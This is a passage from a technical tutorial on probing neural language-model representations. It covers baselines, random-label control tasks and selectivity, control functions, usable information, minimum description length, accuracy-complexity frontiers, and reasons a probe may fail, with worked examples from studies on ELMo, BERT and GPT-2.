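To find out whether the answers reflect the probe's knowledge or that of the model under study, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on biographies of invented people. The probe hadn't seen these biographies.

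- **Plausible biographies.** When people's countries and tastes matched the associations of their names, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. The text-only baseline scored 36 per cent, so much could be guessed from a name.
- **Shuffled biographies.** When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3 per cent. The probes' answers matched the original details, which the target had never learned, better than the shuffled ones it had.
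- **Fantasy biographies.** When the details were themselves invented, such as made-up countries, both methods scored zero on every question.

In another test, the probe had learned the fantasy biographies and the target had not. The target's activations therefore couldn't contain the answers, so any correct answer had to come from the probe's own training or from guessing. LIT was still right on 12 to 45 per cent of the questions, depending on the topic, and Patchscopes on 24 to 50 per cent. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each topic had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets several attempts at each question.

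Language-model probes could still read privileged information despite these results, but testing this requires a text-only baseline and questions on which the probe and the target have different knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the two models respond differently. If the probe changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading something from them.

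### Choosing and running the baselines

A baseline is fair only if its probe has the same design, training data, data split and amount of tuning as the main probe. An untrained network also needs to be tested with several sets of random weights. Zhang and Bowman's two sets gave scores within 0.2 points of each other when the probes had all the training data, but supertag scores differed by 1.1 points when the probes had only 1 per cent of the data.

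| Baseline | What beating it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing or the majority label | The representation contains information about the label that this probe can use | Whether the raw input works just as well |
| Raw input | The system made the property easier for this kind of probe to read | Whether this required training, and whether the two probes could draw on equally much of the input |
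| Untrained network of the same design | Training made the property easier to read | Whether the probe relies on the property or on something related, such as neighbouring words |
| Surface features | The cues tested can't account for the whole score | Cues that nobody tested, and stronger classifiers on the same text |
| Baseline joined to the representation, compared with the baseline alone | The representation adds usable information that the baseline lacks | Where the added information comes from |
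| Text-only language model, for probes that are language models | The activations helped the probe to answer | Whether the answers reflect the target's knowledge or the probe's |
| Model trained directly on the property | The reference model fell short of the true limit | How high the true limit is |

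## Control tasks with random labels

Unlike a baseline, which changes the probe's input, a control task changes only the labels, replacing them with random ones that the network can't have learned. If a probe predicts these random labels on new data, it must have memorised them from its training examples, and it could have learned part of the real task the same way.

Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, Hewitt notes that nobody credits a camera with learning to classify images because a network can learn to label its photographs. In an English version of the post's toy-language example, a representation marks nouns but doesn't distinguish verbs from adjectives. If the representation also carries each word's identity, a probe can learn from labelled examples that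 "eat" is a verb and "tall" is an adjective. The probe then labels all three classes correctly, although the representation marks only nouns.

### The control for parts of speech

The real task is to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence. Linguists call a word as a vocabulary item a word type, and each of its occurrences a token. The control works as follows:

1. List every word type in the text.
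2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type. Common tags are more likely, in proportion to their share of the real tokens.
3. Give every token its type's random tag, in both the training and the test sentences.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
5. Score it on the test sentences, and subtract this score from the score on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

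Suppose we randomly assign the tag "adverb" to the word "walk". It then counts as an adverb both in "they walk home", where it is really a verb, and in "a long walk", where it is really a noun. A probe can only learn this by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Knowing grammar would not help, because the assignment doesn't depend on grammar.

Even a probe that memorises the label of every training word can't score 100 per cent on the control task, because some test words never occur in the training sentences. The ceiling is the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If that share is 97 per cent and chance accuracy is 13 per cent, the ceiling is 97 + 3 × 0.13, or about 97.4 per cent. If the share is 80 per cent, the ceiling is 82.6 per cent.

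Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edges, the links in a grammatical analysis that connect each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog barked loudly", "the" depends on "dog", and "dog" and "loudly" depend on "barked". For each word, the probe has to pick out the word in the sentence that it depends on. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. These rules work in sentences of any length, whereas a fixed position such as "the ninth word" doesn't exist in shorter sentences. If the rule is "last" for "the", "itself" for "dog" and "first" for "loudly", the control labels link "the" to "loudly", "dog" to "dog" and "loudly" to "the". These links don't form a grammatical tree, which is acceptable because the real task also scores each link separately.

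### What the first experiments found

Hewitt and Liang probed the first context layer of ELMo, the language model from the conditional-probing example. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences. For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which gives each candidate parent j of word i the score hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a learned matrix. The first three columns of figures are for unrestricted probes. The next column gives the selectivity with dropout, which switches off a random 40 per cent of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step. The last gives the selectivity with a restriction that the researchers picked by hand for its selectivity.

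| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | With dropout | With chosen restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Parts of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
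| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The paper's discussion credits the unrestricted bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7. According to its table, that is the figure with dropout.)

In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The control scores show that the probe with the hidden layer can memorise an arbitrary tag for most of the vocabulary, so its small advantage on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. A researcher who saw only the real-task scores would miss this memorisation and call the two probes equivalent, or slightly prefer the one with the hidden layer.

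The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "Kan.-based National Pizza", but it often tagged singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "proper noun" and "ends like a plural" separately and then combined them, and that the linear probe is less able to combine features this way. If so, the plural tag came from the probe, and ELMo need not have represented the name as plural.

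They tried several ways to restrict the probes:

- **A smaller hidden layer** worked best for parts of speech. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12.2.
- **A penalty on large weights** helped most with dependency edges, but only at certain strengths.
- **Less training data** raised selectivity on parts of speech and badly hurt real accuracy on dependency edges.
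- **Dropout** did little for probes with hidden layers on parts of speech, although it was the most popular restriction at the time. It did raise the bilinear probe's selectivity by about 10 points, more than the penalty that Hewitt and Liang chose for that probe.
- **Stopping the training early** had little effect on parts of speech and some benefit for dependency edges.

Part of the gain in selectivity from using less training data is automatic. With 400 training sentences instead of 39,832, many more test words are new to the probe, which lowers the highest accuracy it can reach on the control task. Selectivity therefore rises even if the probe is just as good at memorising the words it has seen.

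### How selectivity reversed a ranking of layers

Earlier studies found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first context layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers and an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The control accuracies in this table were calculated by subtracting one of their reported figures from another.

| Vectors | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: real | Hidden layer: control | Hidden layer: selectivity |
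|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity to guess the tag, and that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If so, the probe could be more accurate on the first layer even if that layer doesn't represent parts of speech any better.

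A probe with a hidden layer predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from an untrained network than from ELMo's second layer. But the probe is much worse at memorising words from the second layer, so its accuracy there probably relies more on something that ELMo learned. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech.

The reversal doesn't prove that the second layer is better. Hewitt's post says that the result "merely reopens the question", and results from conditional probing support this caution, because the first layer stayed slightly ahead even when the probes also received the word's identity. The second layer isn't always more selective, either. For the bilinear probe on dependency edges, Hewitt and Liang's table gives a selectivity of 6.7 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second, although they write that probes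 on the second layer are more selective throughout.

### Shuffling the labels item by item

Barez and colleagues write that a control task "assigns random labels to inputs". This definition omits the requirement that every occurrence of a word type get the same label. Many researchers instead shuffle labels independently across all items, which is a different test.

Suppose "walk" occurs 50 times in the training sentences and 5 times in the test sentences. In a control task, all 55 occurrences have the same random tag, so a probe that remembers it gets the 5 test cases right. After an item-by-item shuffle, the 55 occurrences have unrelated tags. A powerful probe might memorise all 50 training cases, but they contain no information about the other 5. Held-out accuracy therefore falls to chance for a linear probe and for a probe with a million hidden units alike, and it can't show how much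 either one memorises. (Accuracy on the shuffled training items does measure this. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work that used such labels to show that neural networks can fit pure noise.)

If the shuffled score is above chance, information about the test labels has leaked into the procedure. For example, a researcher might choose the best of ten layers by test score. With 100 test items and two equally common labels, each layer's score on shuffled labels has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the ten scores are independent, the best will average about 58 per cent instead of 50. The researcher can detect this leak by shuffling the labels before any other step and then running the whole procedure.

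Shuffling labels item by item misses the leak between neighbouring steps of an episode, because each step gets its own label and recognising the episode no longer helps the probe predict it. Giving all steps of an episode the same label, chosen by a coin toss, would reveal this leak.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) shows how easily the two tests get mixed up. Its probes predict the answer, from A to D, to multiple-choice questions about images. For the control, each question received a random letter, which stayed fixed through five-fold cross-validation. According to the appendix, any above-chance score on this control is due to the probe's capacity. But fixing the letter only matters if the same question appears in both training and test data. If each question contributes one vector, as seems to be the case, no probe could do better than about 25 per cent on the control. The reported selectivity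 of more than 25 points at one position in the model's processing then means that the probe got more than half of the real answers right, which is well above chance but doesn't rule out memorising.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to tell from the vectors for two country names whether the countries share a border. For the control, they permuted the labels, and control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models. Selectivity, at 0.30 to 0.37, was therefore roughly accuracy minus 0.5. However, the same countries presumably occurred in both the training and test pairs, so a probe might memorise facts about individual countries, such as that Madagascar borders no other country. A control for this could put each country at a random place on an invented map and label each pair by whether the two countries are neighbours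 there.

### Designing a control for another setting

The first step in designing a control task is to identify what the probe could memorise. This must be something that appears in both the training and the test data, as words do. Suppose a probe predicts from a robot's memory whether a door is locked. If the lock state never changes within a house, and the test episodes take place in the same 20 houses as the training episodes, the probe could memorise the state for each house. The control should therefore give each house a random lock state. If the probe scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 88 per cent on the random ones, it has probably learned to recognise houses.

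With only 20 houses, a single draw of random labels may resemble the real labels by luck. Random labels match the real ones for 10 houses on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The control therefore needs several draws, and each control probe should have the same design, data and tuning as the real probe.

**Position in a chain of reasoning.** In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the probes could have memorised how often patched states from each position lead to the right answer. The study used two controls, and measured selectivity as a difference in AUROC:

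- The origin control gives all states at one position the same random label. A probe can succeed only by working out the position of a state and remembering its label.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Every position keeps its real success rate, but nothing else about a state predicts its label.

For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.836 for the real probes, about 0.615 for the origin control and about 0.552 for the within-position control. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the three figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.533.

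The origin control measures how well a probe could exploit position if each position had an arbitrary label. The within-position control measures how much position helps with the actual success rates, so it better shows how far position explains the real score. Position usually explains little, but the average hides exceptions. On multi-step arithmetic, LLaMA's probe had an AUROC of 0.879 but a within-position selectivity of only 0.180, so position alone gave an AUROC of about 0.70. On questions about causes, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.524, slightly below the origin control (selectivity −0.021).

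Some systems have to track a state that they update with every symbol, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests probes for such states by pairing one sequence with the full series of labels from another. The labels still change over time as usual, but they no longer match the symbols. A probe can then do no better on new sequences than guessing the most common label at each position.

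The control probes scored about as well as guessing by position, over ten permutations and three versions of each model. They scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on the odd-or-even task, where guessing by position gives 0.500, and about 0.242 on a task with nested brackets, where it gives the same score. The real probes scored at least 0.9997 on both tasks, which rules out position as the explanation. This control doesn't measure how well the probe can memorise sequences, for the same reason that an item-by-item shuffle doesn't measure how well it memorises words.

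A probe might memorise pairs of neighbouring words instead of single ones, as Zhang and Bowman suspected. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) follows 12 properties through the training of two language models. Some were statistics of word sequences, such as how likely a word is given the two before it. The control for these properties gave each pair or triple of words a random value.

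However, they also kept every pair and triple in the test data out of the training data, so memorising training labels could not help the probe on the test data. The control probes' R² was negative throughout. Always predicting the average gives an R² of zero, and a probe does worse than that if it makes predictions far from the average for unfamiliar pairs. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score, so the negative control scores made it higher than the real score. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.60 and a control R² of −0.15 would have a selectivity of 0.75. Treating negative control scores as zero would prevent this, but the control would still not measure memorisation.

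**Numbers as targets.** When the target is a number and the score is an error, subtracting the control is hard to interpret. A difference of 1,000 kilometres means little unless we know how large the errors were. Liétard and colleagues used the proportional error reduction,

PER = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

A PER of 0.5 means the probe's error is half the control's, 0 means the probe does no better than the control, and a negative value means it does worse. With squared errors and a control probe that learns to predict the average, PER is about the same as R².

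They used it to study whether language models' vectors for place names contain the places' coordinates. With a one-hidden-layer probe, PER for cities ranged from 0.424 for GPT-2 to 0.666 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the probes could often place a city on the right continent but could not locate it much more precisely.

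A ratio can also look good because its denominator, the control error, is high. When linear probes predicted countries' populations, GPT-2 had the highest PER of the six models, at 0.372. Liétard and colleagues explain that GPT-2's control error was unusually high, and that its error on the real task was the largest of all. So a paper that reports the ratio should also report both errors.

One study that probed for the locations of places used a control that permuted the coordinates among them, so memorising the training labels would not help on the test set. But the study split the data at random, so most test cities were in the same country as some of the training cities. A probe that recognised a city's country could guess the city's location from the other cities there. To measure this effect, a control could move each country's cities together to a random spot on the globe.

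### Objections and replies

**The representation helps with random labels too.** Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) challenged the idea that a control score depends only on the probe in *Probing via Prompting*. Their new probe is a prompt. GPT-2 receives a sentence, the word to be tagged and a learned prefix of 200 vectors, and has to produce the word's tag as its next token. They compared this with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers, and also ran all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

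| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real | Trained GPT-2: control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real | Random GPT-2: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

On the trained model, the prompt is the least selective probe, which suggests that it learns the most itself. On the random model, it barely beats always giving the most common tag (12.6 per cent on the real task and 6.6 on the control), which suggests that it learns the least. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the prompt would have scored about 74.5 per cent on both models. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy also depends on the representation.

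Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on this, because the same linear probe had control accuracies from 65 to 76 per cent depending on the vectors. To learn the random tags, the probe needs vectors that identify each word. Control accuracy therefore measures how well one kind of probe can memorise words from one kind of vector, and it shouldn't be used as a fixed rating of the probe.

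The results of the two studies conflict on whether training a network makes it easier for a probe to memorise random labels. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network gave higher control scores than ELMo, while Li and colleagues' gave much lower scores than GPT-2. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network received trained word vectors, whereas every weight in the random GPT-2 was random. Differences in selectivity in Li and colleagues' study also don't depend only on the probes' power, because the linear probe took only the last layer as input and the probe with hidden layers took a weighted mixture of all layers.

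**A probe that can memorise may not have done so on the real task.** A control accuracy of 92.8 per cent shows how well a probe does when it can succeed only by memorising, but the real task may offer a grammatical signal that is easier to learn. Selectivity can't show how much the probe memorised there, but a baseline can show how accurate memorising alone would be. In Zhang and Bowman's data, giving each word its most common tag was right 89.9 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues tested whether Pythia-410M, a small language model, anticipates a singular or plural verb. Their probe was right 93 per cent of the time and a rule based on the last word before the verb was right 84.7 per cent of the time, so only the difference of about 8 points needs an explanation beyond that word.

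**No threshold separates good selectivity from bad.** Hewitt and Liang propose none, and a universal one would make little sense because the highest possible selectivity varies between tasks. With two equally common labels, a probe that memorises nothing still scores 50 per cent on the control, so its selectivity can't exceed 50 points. With 45 tags and a chance level of 13 per cent, selectivity could reach 87 points. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control for six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer for all of them except Igbo. They link this to the models' training data, which contain little from Igbo's language family, Volta-Niger, so the models can transfer less from related languages. But selectivity also depends on how many test words appeared in the probe's training data, which differs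 between languages. Words in isiXhosa have many forms, so more of its test words are likely to be new, which lowers the highest possible control score and raises selectivity.

It is more informative to report the control score as a share of what was possible:

(control accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

With the assumed ceiling of 97.4 and chance level of 13, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain from memorising, and their probe with one hidden layer achieved 95 per cent. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced that probe's gain to 80 per cent of the possible gain.

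Zero isn't a natural threshold for selectivity either. Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict the length of a dependency link and a word's depth in the grammatical tree, and both had negative selectivity throughout the models' training. Selectivity was negative because the control task was easier than the real ones. Its random labels depended only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations, whereas both properties depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, so the probes had picked up something.

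**High selectivity doesn't rule out shortcuts.** Random labels remove every connection with the real ones, including misleading connections. If long prompts are usually labeled "difficult", a probe that detects only length will do well on the real task and badly on the control. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property" is therefore too strong. Sahoo and colleagues trained probes on three kinds of reasoning, each from its own dataset. Those probes would have been highly selective even if they had detected only which dataset an example came from.

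**A control task is uninformative when no test word appears in the training data.** Datta and colleagues therefore did not use one for their letter-counting probes. The formula for the ceiling supports their decision, because the ceiling equals chance when every test word is new.

But the probe could memorise something smaller than a word. Language models split long words into pieces, and in the main version of the experiment the probe read the vector at the word's last piece. The researchers kept only whole words separate between the training and test data, so "organisation" could be in one and "privatisation" in the other. If both end in the same piece, a probe could memorise that this piece goes with several i's. Giving each final piece a random count would test this. In another version, the researchers probed single pieces and kept those separate too, which protects better against this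 kind of memorisation.

Aduah and Meyer used no control task for two of their three properties, and compared the probes with untrained networks instead. News topics belong to whole articles, which don't recur, and names of people and places often span several words, so it isn't obvious what should receive the random label. One option for names would be to treat each distinct name as a type, so that "Lagos State" has the same random label wherever it occurs. The control would be informative only to the extent that the same names appear in both the training and test sets, and the ceiling would show how much they overlap.

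## Choosing the probe's power and reading a failed probe

A probe's power is the range of relations between representation and label that it can learn. Control tasks show that powerful probes memorise easily, but a weak probe can miss a property that the representation encodes. Researchers disagree about how much power is right, mainly because they use probes to answer different questions.

### The case for simple probes and the case for powerful ones

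Researchers who favour simple probes want to know what is easy to extract. Alain and Bengio used linear probes because an image classifier's last layer is itself linear, so the earlier layers have to make the categories linearly separable. Belinkov recounts that Hupkes and colleagues worried that a complex probe might infer features the network doesn't use.

However, the argument from the last layer only covers the labels the network was trained to predict. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) repeat an earlier objection that training gives most networks no incentive to make other information linearly separable. A language model could store a word's grammatical role in a form that its later layers can use but a linear probe can't extract.

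In their earlier paper, Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available, however large, because they want to know how much information a representation contains. A probe's cross-entropy only gives a lower bound on that information, so a more accurate probe gives a better estimate. They therefore trained 50 neural networks of various sizes on each representation and kept the one that did best on validation data.

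They also object to penalising probes for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising words. As an alternative to control tasks, they propose control functions, which leave the labels alone and simplify the representation. Their control functions keep only the word's identity and replace the rest with a vector that is the same in every sentence. If c(R) is the simplified representation, the gain is

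G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

The gain is the information about the label T that the representation R adds to the control c(R). Its estimate is the best probe's cross-entropy on c(R) minus the best probe's cross-entropy on R. With fastText vectors as the control, BERT's gain for English parts of speech was 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as "subject", the gain was 0.55 bits, or 12 per cent of the uncertainty. This was the largest percentage gain over fastText in any of the 11 languages.

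For parts of speech, the estimated gain was negative in six of the 11 languages, including Turkish. A true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is computed from R. In those six languages, then, even the best of 50 networks failed to extract some of the information in R.

The larger difficulty is that, by the data-processing inequality, a representation can't contain more information about a word's grammar than its input does. If a network loses no information, whether or not it has been trained, the true gain measures only how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's grammar. Any difference in score between two such networks must then come from how well the probes learned, which is what supporters of simple probes wanted to study.

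*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) defends the distinction between what the representation encodes and what the probe learns, since both affect the cross-entropy. It also derives nearly the same estimation error for control tasks and control functions when both use cross-entropy.

Their experiments support this equivalence less well. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one method gave correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are weak, so a researcher could easily choose different probes under different criteria.

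### Usable information

Information can also be defined relative to a family of probes, so that both sides' questions have answers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* does this as follows. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and let f(R) be the probabilities that a probe f assigns to the labels. Then

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(R)[Y] for any f in V,

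I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R).

The symbol ∅ means the probe receives no representation and can only learn how common each label is. The family has to include probes that ignore their input, which ensures I_V is never negative.

Suppose two coordinates of a robot's memory are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a door is locked exactly when they match. The best linear probe gives a 50 per cent probability of "locked" in every case, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. Adding a small hidden layer lets a probe predict the lock perfectly, which raises the usable information to 1 bit.

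If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues set out to estimate. If V contains only linear predictions of a number, all with the same fixed spread, usable information equals R² times the number's variance, up to a constant. So a researcher who reports R² from a linear regression is already measuring usable information for that family.

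The paper also proves that the error of an estimate from n examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is larger for richer families. The family therefore has to be specific. "Networks with one hidden layer" is too vague, because with enough hidden units such a network can approximate almost any function.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 with the representation and 0.5 without it, the representation contributes log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. If the probability with the representation is only 0.2, the contribution is −1.32 bits. A negative value means the probe would have done better on that case without the representation.

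### Description length

Usable information is defined by the best probe in a family, regardless of how much data it takes to find that probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in their score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels exactly.

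Their online code sends the labels in S blocks. Bob has no trained probe at first, so each of the n₁ labels in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to compress the next one. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far. The total is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₂ˢ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(Yᵢ | Rᵢ),

where Yᵢ and Rᵢ are the labels and representations in block i, and pᵢ₋₁ is the probe trained on all the earlier blocks. A label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and almost nothing if the probe was nearly certain of it.

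Suppose a probe predicts whether a robot faces north, east, south or west. In representation A, one unit is active for each heading. In representation B, the units for the headings differ from room to room, so the probe has to learn each room separately. Trained on all 800 examples, both probes are right on 95 per cent of new cases. These are the costs of sending the 800 labels:

| Block | Labels | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
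|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.4 | 160 |
| All | 800 | | 450 | | 720 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 800 × 2 = 1,600 bits. B's code is 60 per cent longer than A's, although the final accuracies are equal. Voita and Titov also separate the number of bits needed for the data from the number needed for the probe. If both final probes need 0.25 bits per label, the data take 800 × 0.25 = 200 bits in each case, and the remaining 250 bits for A and 520 for B measure the effort of learning the probe.

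They applied the method to ELMo with a two-hidden-layer probe, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech and control tasks. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second context layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 75 per cent more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. The real tags had a shorter code than the random tags in all ten, but higher accuracy in only two.

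The two context layers differ by 0.2 points of accuracy, and their ranking reversed when Voita and Titov changed the random seed. The second layer's description length is 20 per cent longer, and it was the longer of the two for all five seeds. Description length therefore ranks the first layer higher, as conditional probing did, whereas selectivity ranked the second higher.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger dataset, a probe of the first context layer had an accuracy of 97.8 per cent with trained weights and 95.7 per cent with random ones. The description length was 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones.

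In a second method, the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, and the method removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save. On the first context layer, it cut two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Researchers therefore don't have to choose the probe's size by hand.

They still have to choose a prior, which determines in advance which weights take few bits to send. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that a suitable prior could favour almost any probe. The online code needs no explicit prior, but it depends on the probe's design, the training method and the size of the dataset. Suppose that, with more data, B's probe improved to 0.10 bits per label while A's stayed at 0.25. B would save 0.15 bits on each further label, and after 1,800 further labels its code would be as short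 as A's. A study should therefore state the number of labels and show how the number of bits per label changed.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues avoid choosing one level of power by plotting many probes, with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. They measure complexity in several ways:

- **Rank.** A linear probe of rank r uses only r independent directions of the representation. The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix, is a smoother version that is easier to penalise during training.
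- **Memorisation.** This is a probe's accuracy on its own training examples after a random shuffle of the labels. It can compare probes of different designs.

A probe is on the frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If one representation's frontier is higher at every level of complexity, its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of probe. If two frontiers cross, one representation is better for simple probes and the other for complex ones. A study that tested only one probe would find only one of these results.

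Preferring simple probes can mislead, as the left end of the curve shows. For parts of speech, the best representation for very simple probes was a one-hot code, which has one position for each word in the vocabulary and no information about context. Most words usually keep the same tag across contexts, so a weak probe can hardly do better than look up the word. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to conclude that a one-hot code captures more grammar than BERT. They recommend harder tasks, such as working out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, where BERT and similar models did far better than representations without context.

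The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises a curve in one number, but it depends on where the complexity axis ends. Suppose representation A allows 70 per cent accuracy from complexity 2 and 90 per cent from complexity 6, while B allows 80 and 84 per cent at the same complexities. If the axis ends at 10, the areas are 4 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.90 = 6.40 for A and 6.56 for B. If it ends at 20, the areas are 15.40 and 14.96, so A's is larger. The paper advises researchers to show the curves alongside the areas.

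### Why a probe may fail

Early studies often took a probe's low score as evidence that the representation lacked the property. Belinkov quotes one study's conclusion that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". The property may be absent, but there are at least three other possible explanations for a low score.

A probe may fail because the property is in a form it can't read. A more powerful probe might be able to read it, but would also need more data. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) compared linear probes with two kinds of nonlinear probe in 72 settings with 300 sentences each. The probes had to detect whether a sentence mentioned one demographic group or another, such as a man or a woman. The linear probes found a significant signal in 69 settings, networks with one hidden layer in 53, and kernel classifiers in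 46. This shows that a powerful probe can miss something a simple one would find, but not that nonlinear probes are generally worse, because these words are easy to read linearly.

A probe may also fail because the researcher applied it to the wrong layer or at the wrong time. Hai and Li probed every layer of two small language models using sentences, only some of which mentioned a group. The last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead raised the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.060. A robot may keep track of a lock only while it is near the door, so a probe applied at other times could fail.

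Finally, a probe may fail because there are too few examples. When two probes, or a probe and a baseline, are scored on the same cases, McNemar's test uses only the cases where exactly one of them is right. If only the first is right on b cases and only the second on c cases, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With counts of 60 and 40 it is 4.0, but with 6 and 4 it is only 0.4, although the proportions are the same. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimates a study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, by drawing many samples from the test data and counting how often this test is significant. The usual target for power is 80 per cent.

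### When a linear bias probe can detect anything

Hai and Li worked out how large a study must be before a null result is informative. They studied six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). When every sentence mentioned one of the two groups, the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30 per cent of the sentences did and the rest had random labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

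The models hadn't changed, so the drop must come from the data. Let α be the share of marked sentences, meaning those that mention a group, and suppose that the representations of unmarked sentences lie midway between the two groups. Let s be the distance between the groups' average representations, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between dimensions. The highest possible AUROC is then

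α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

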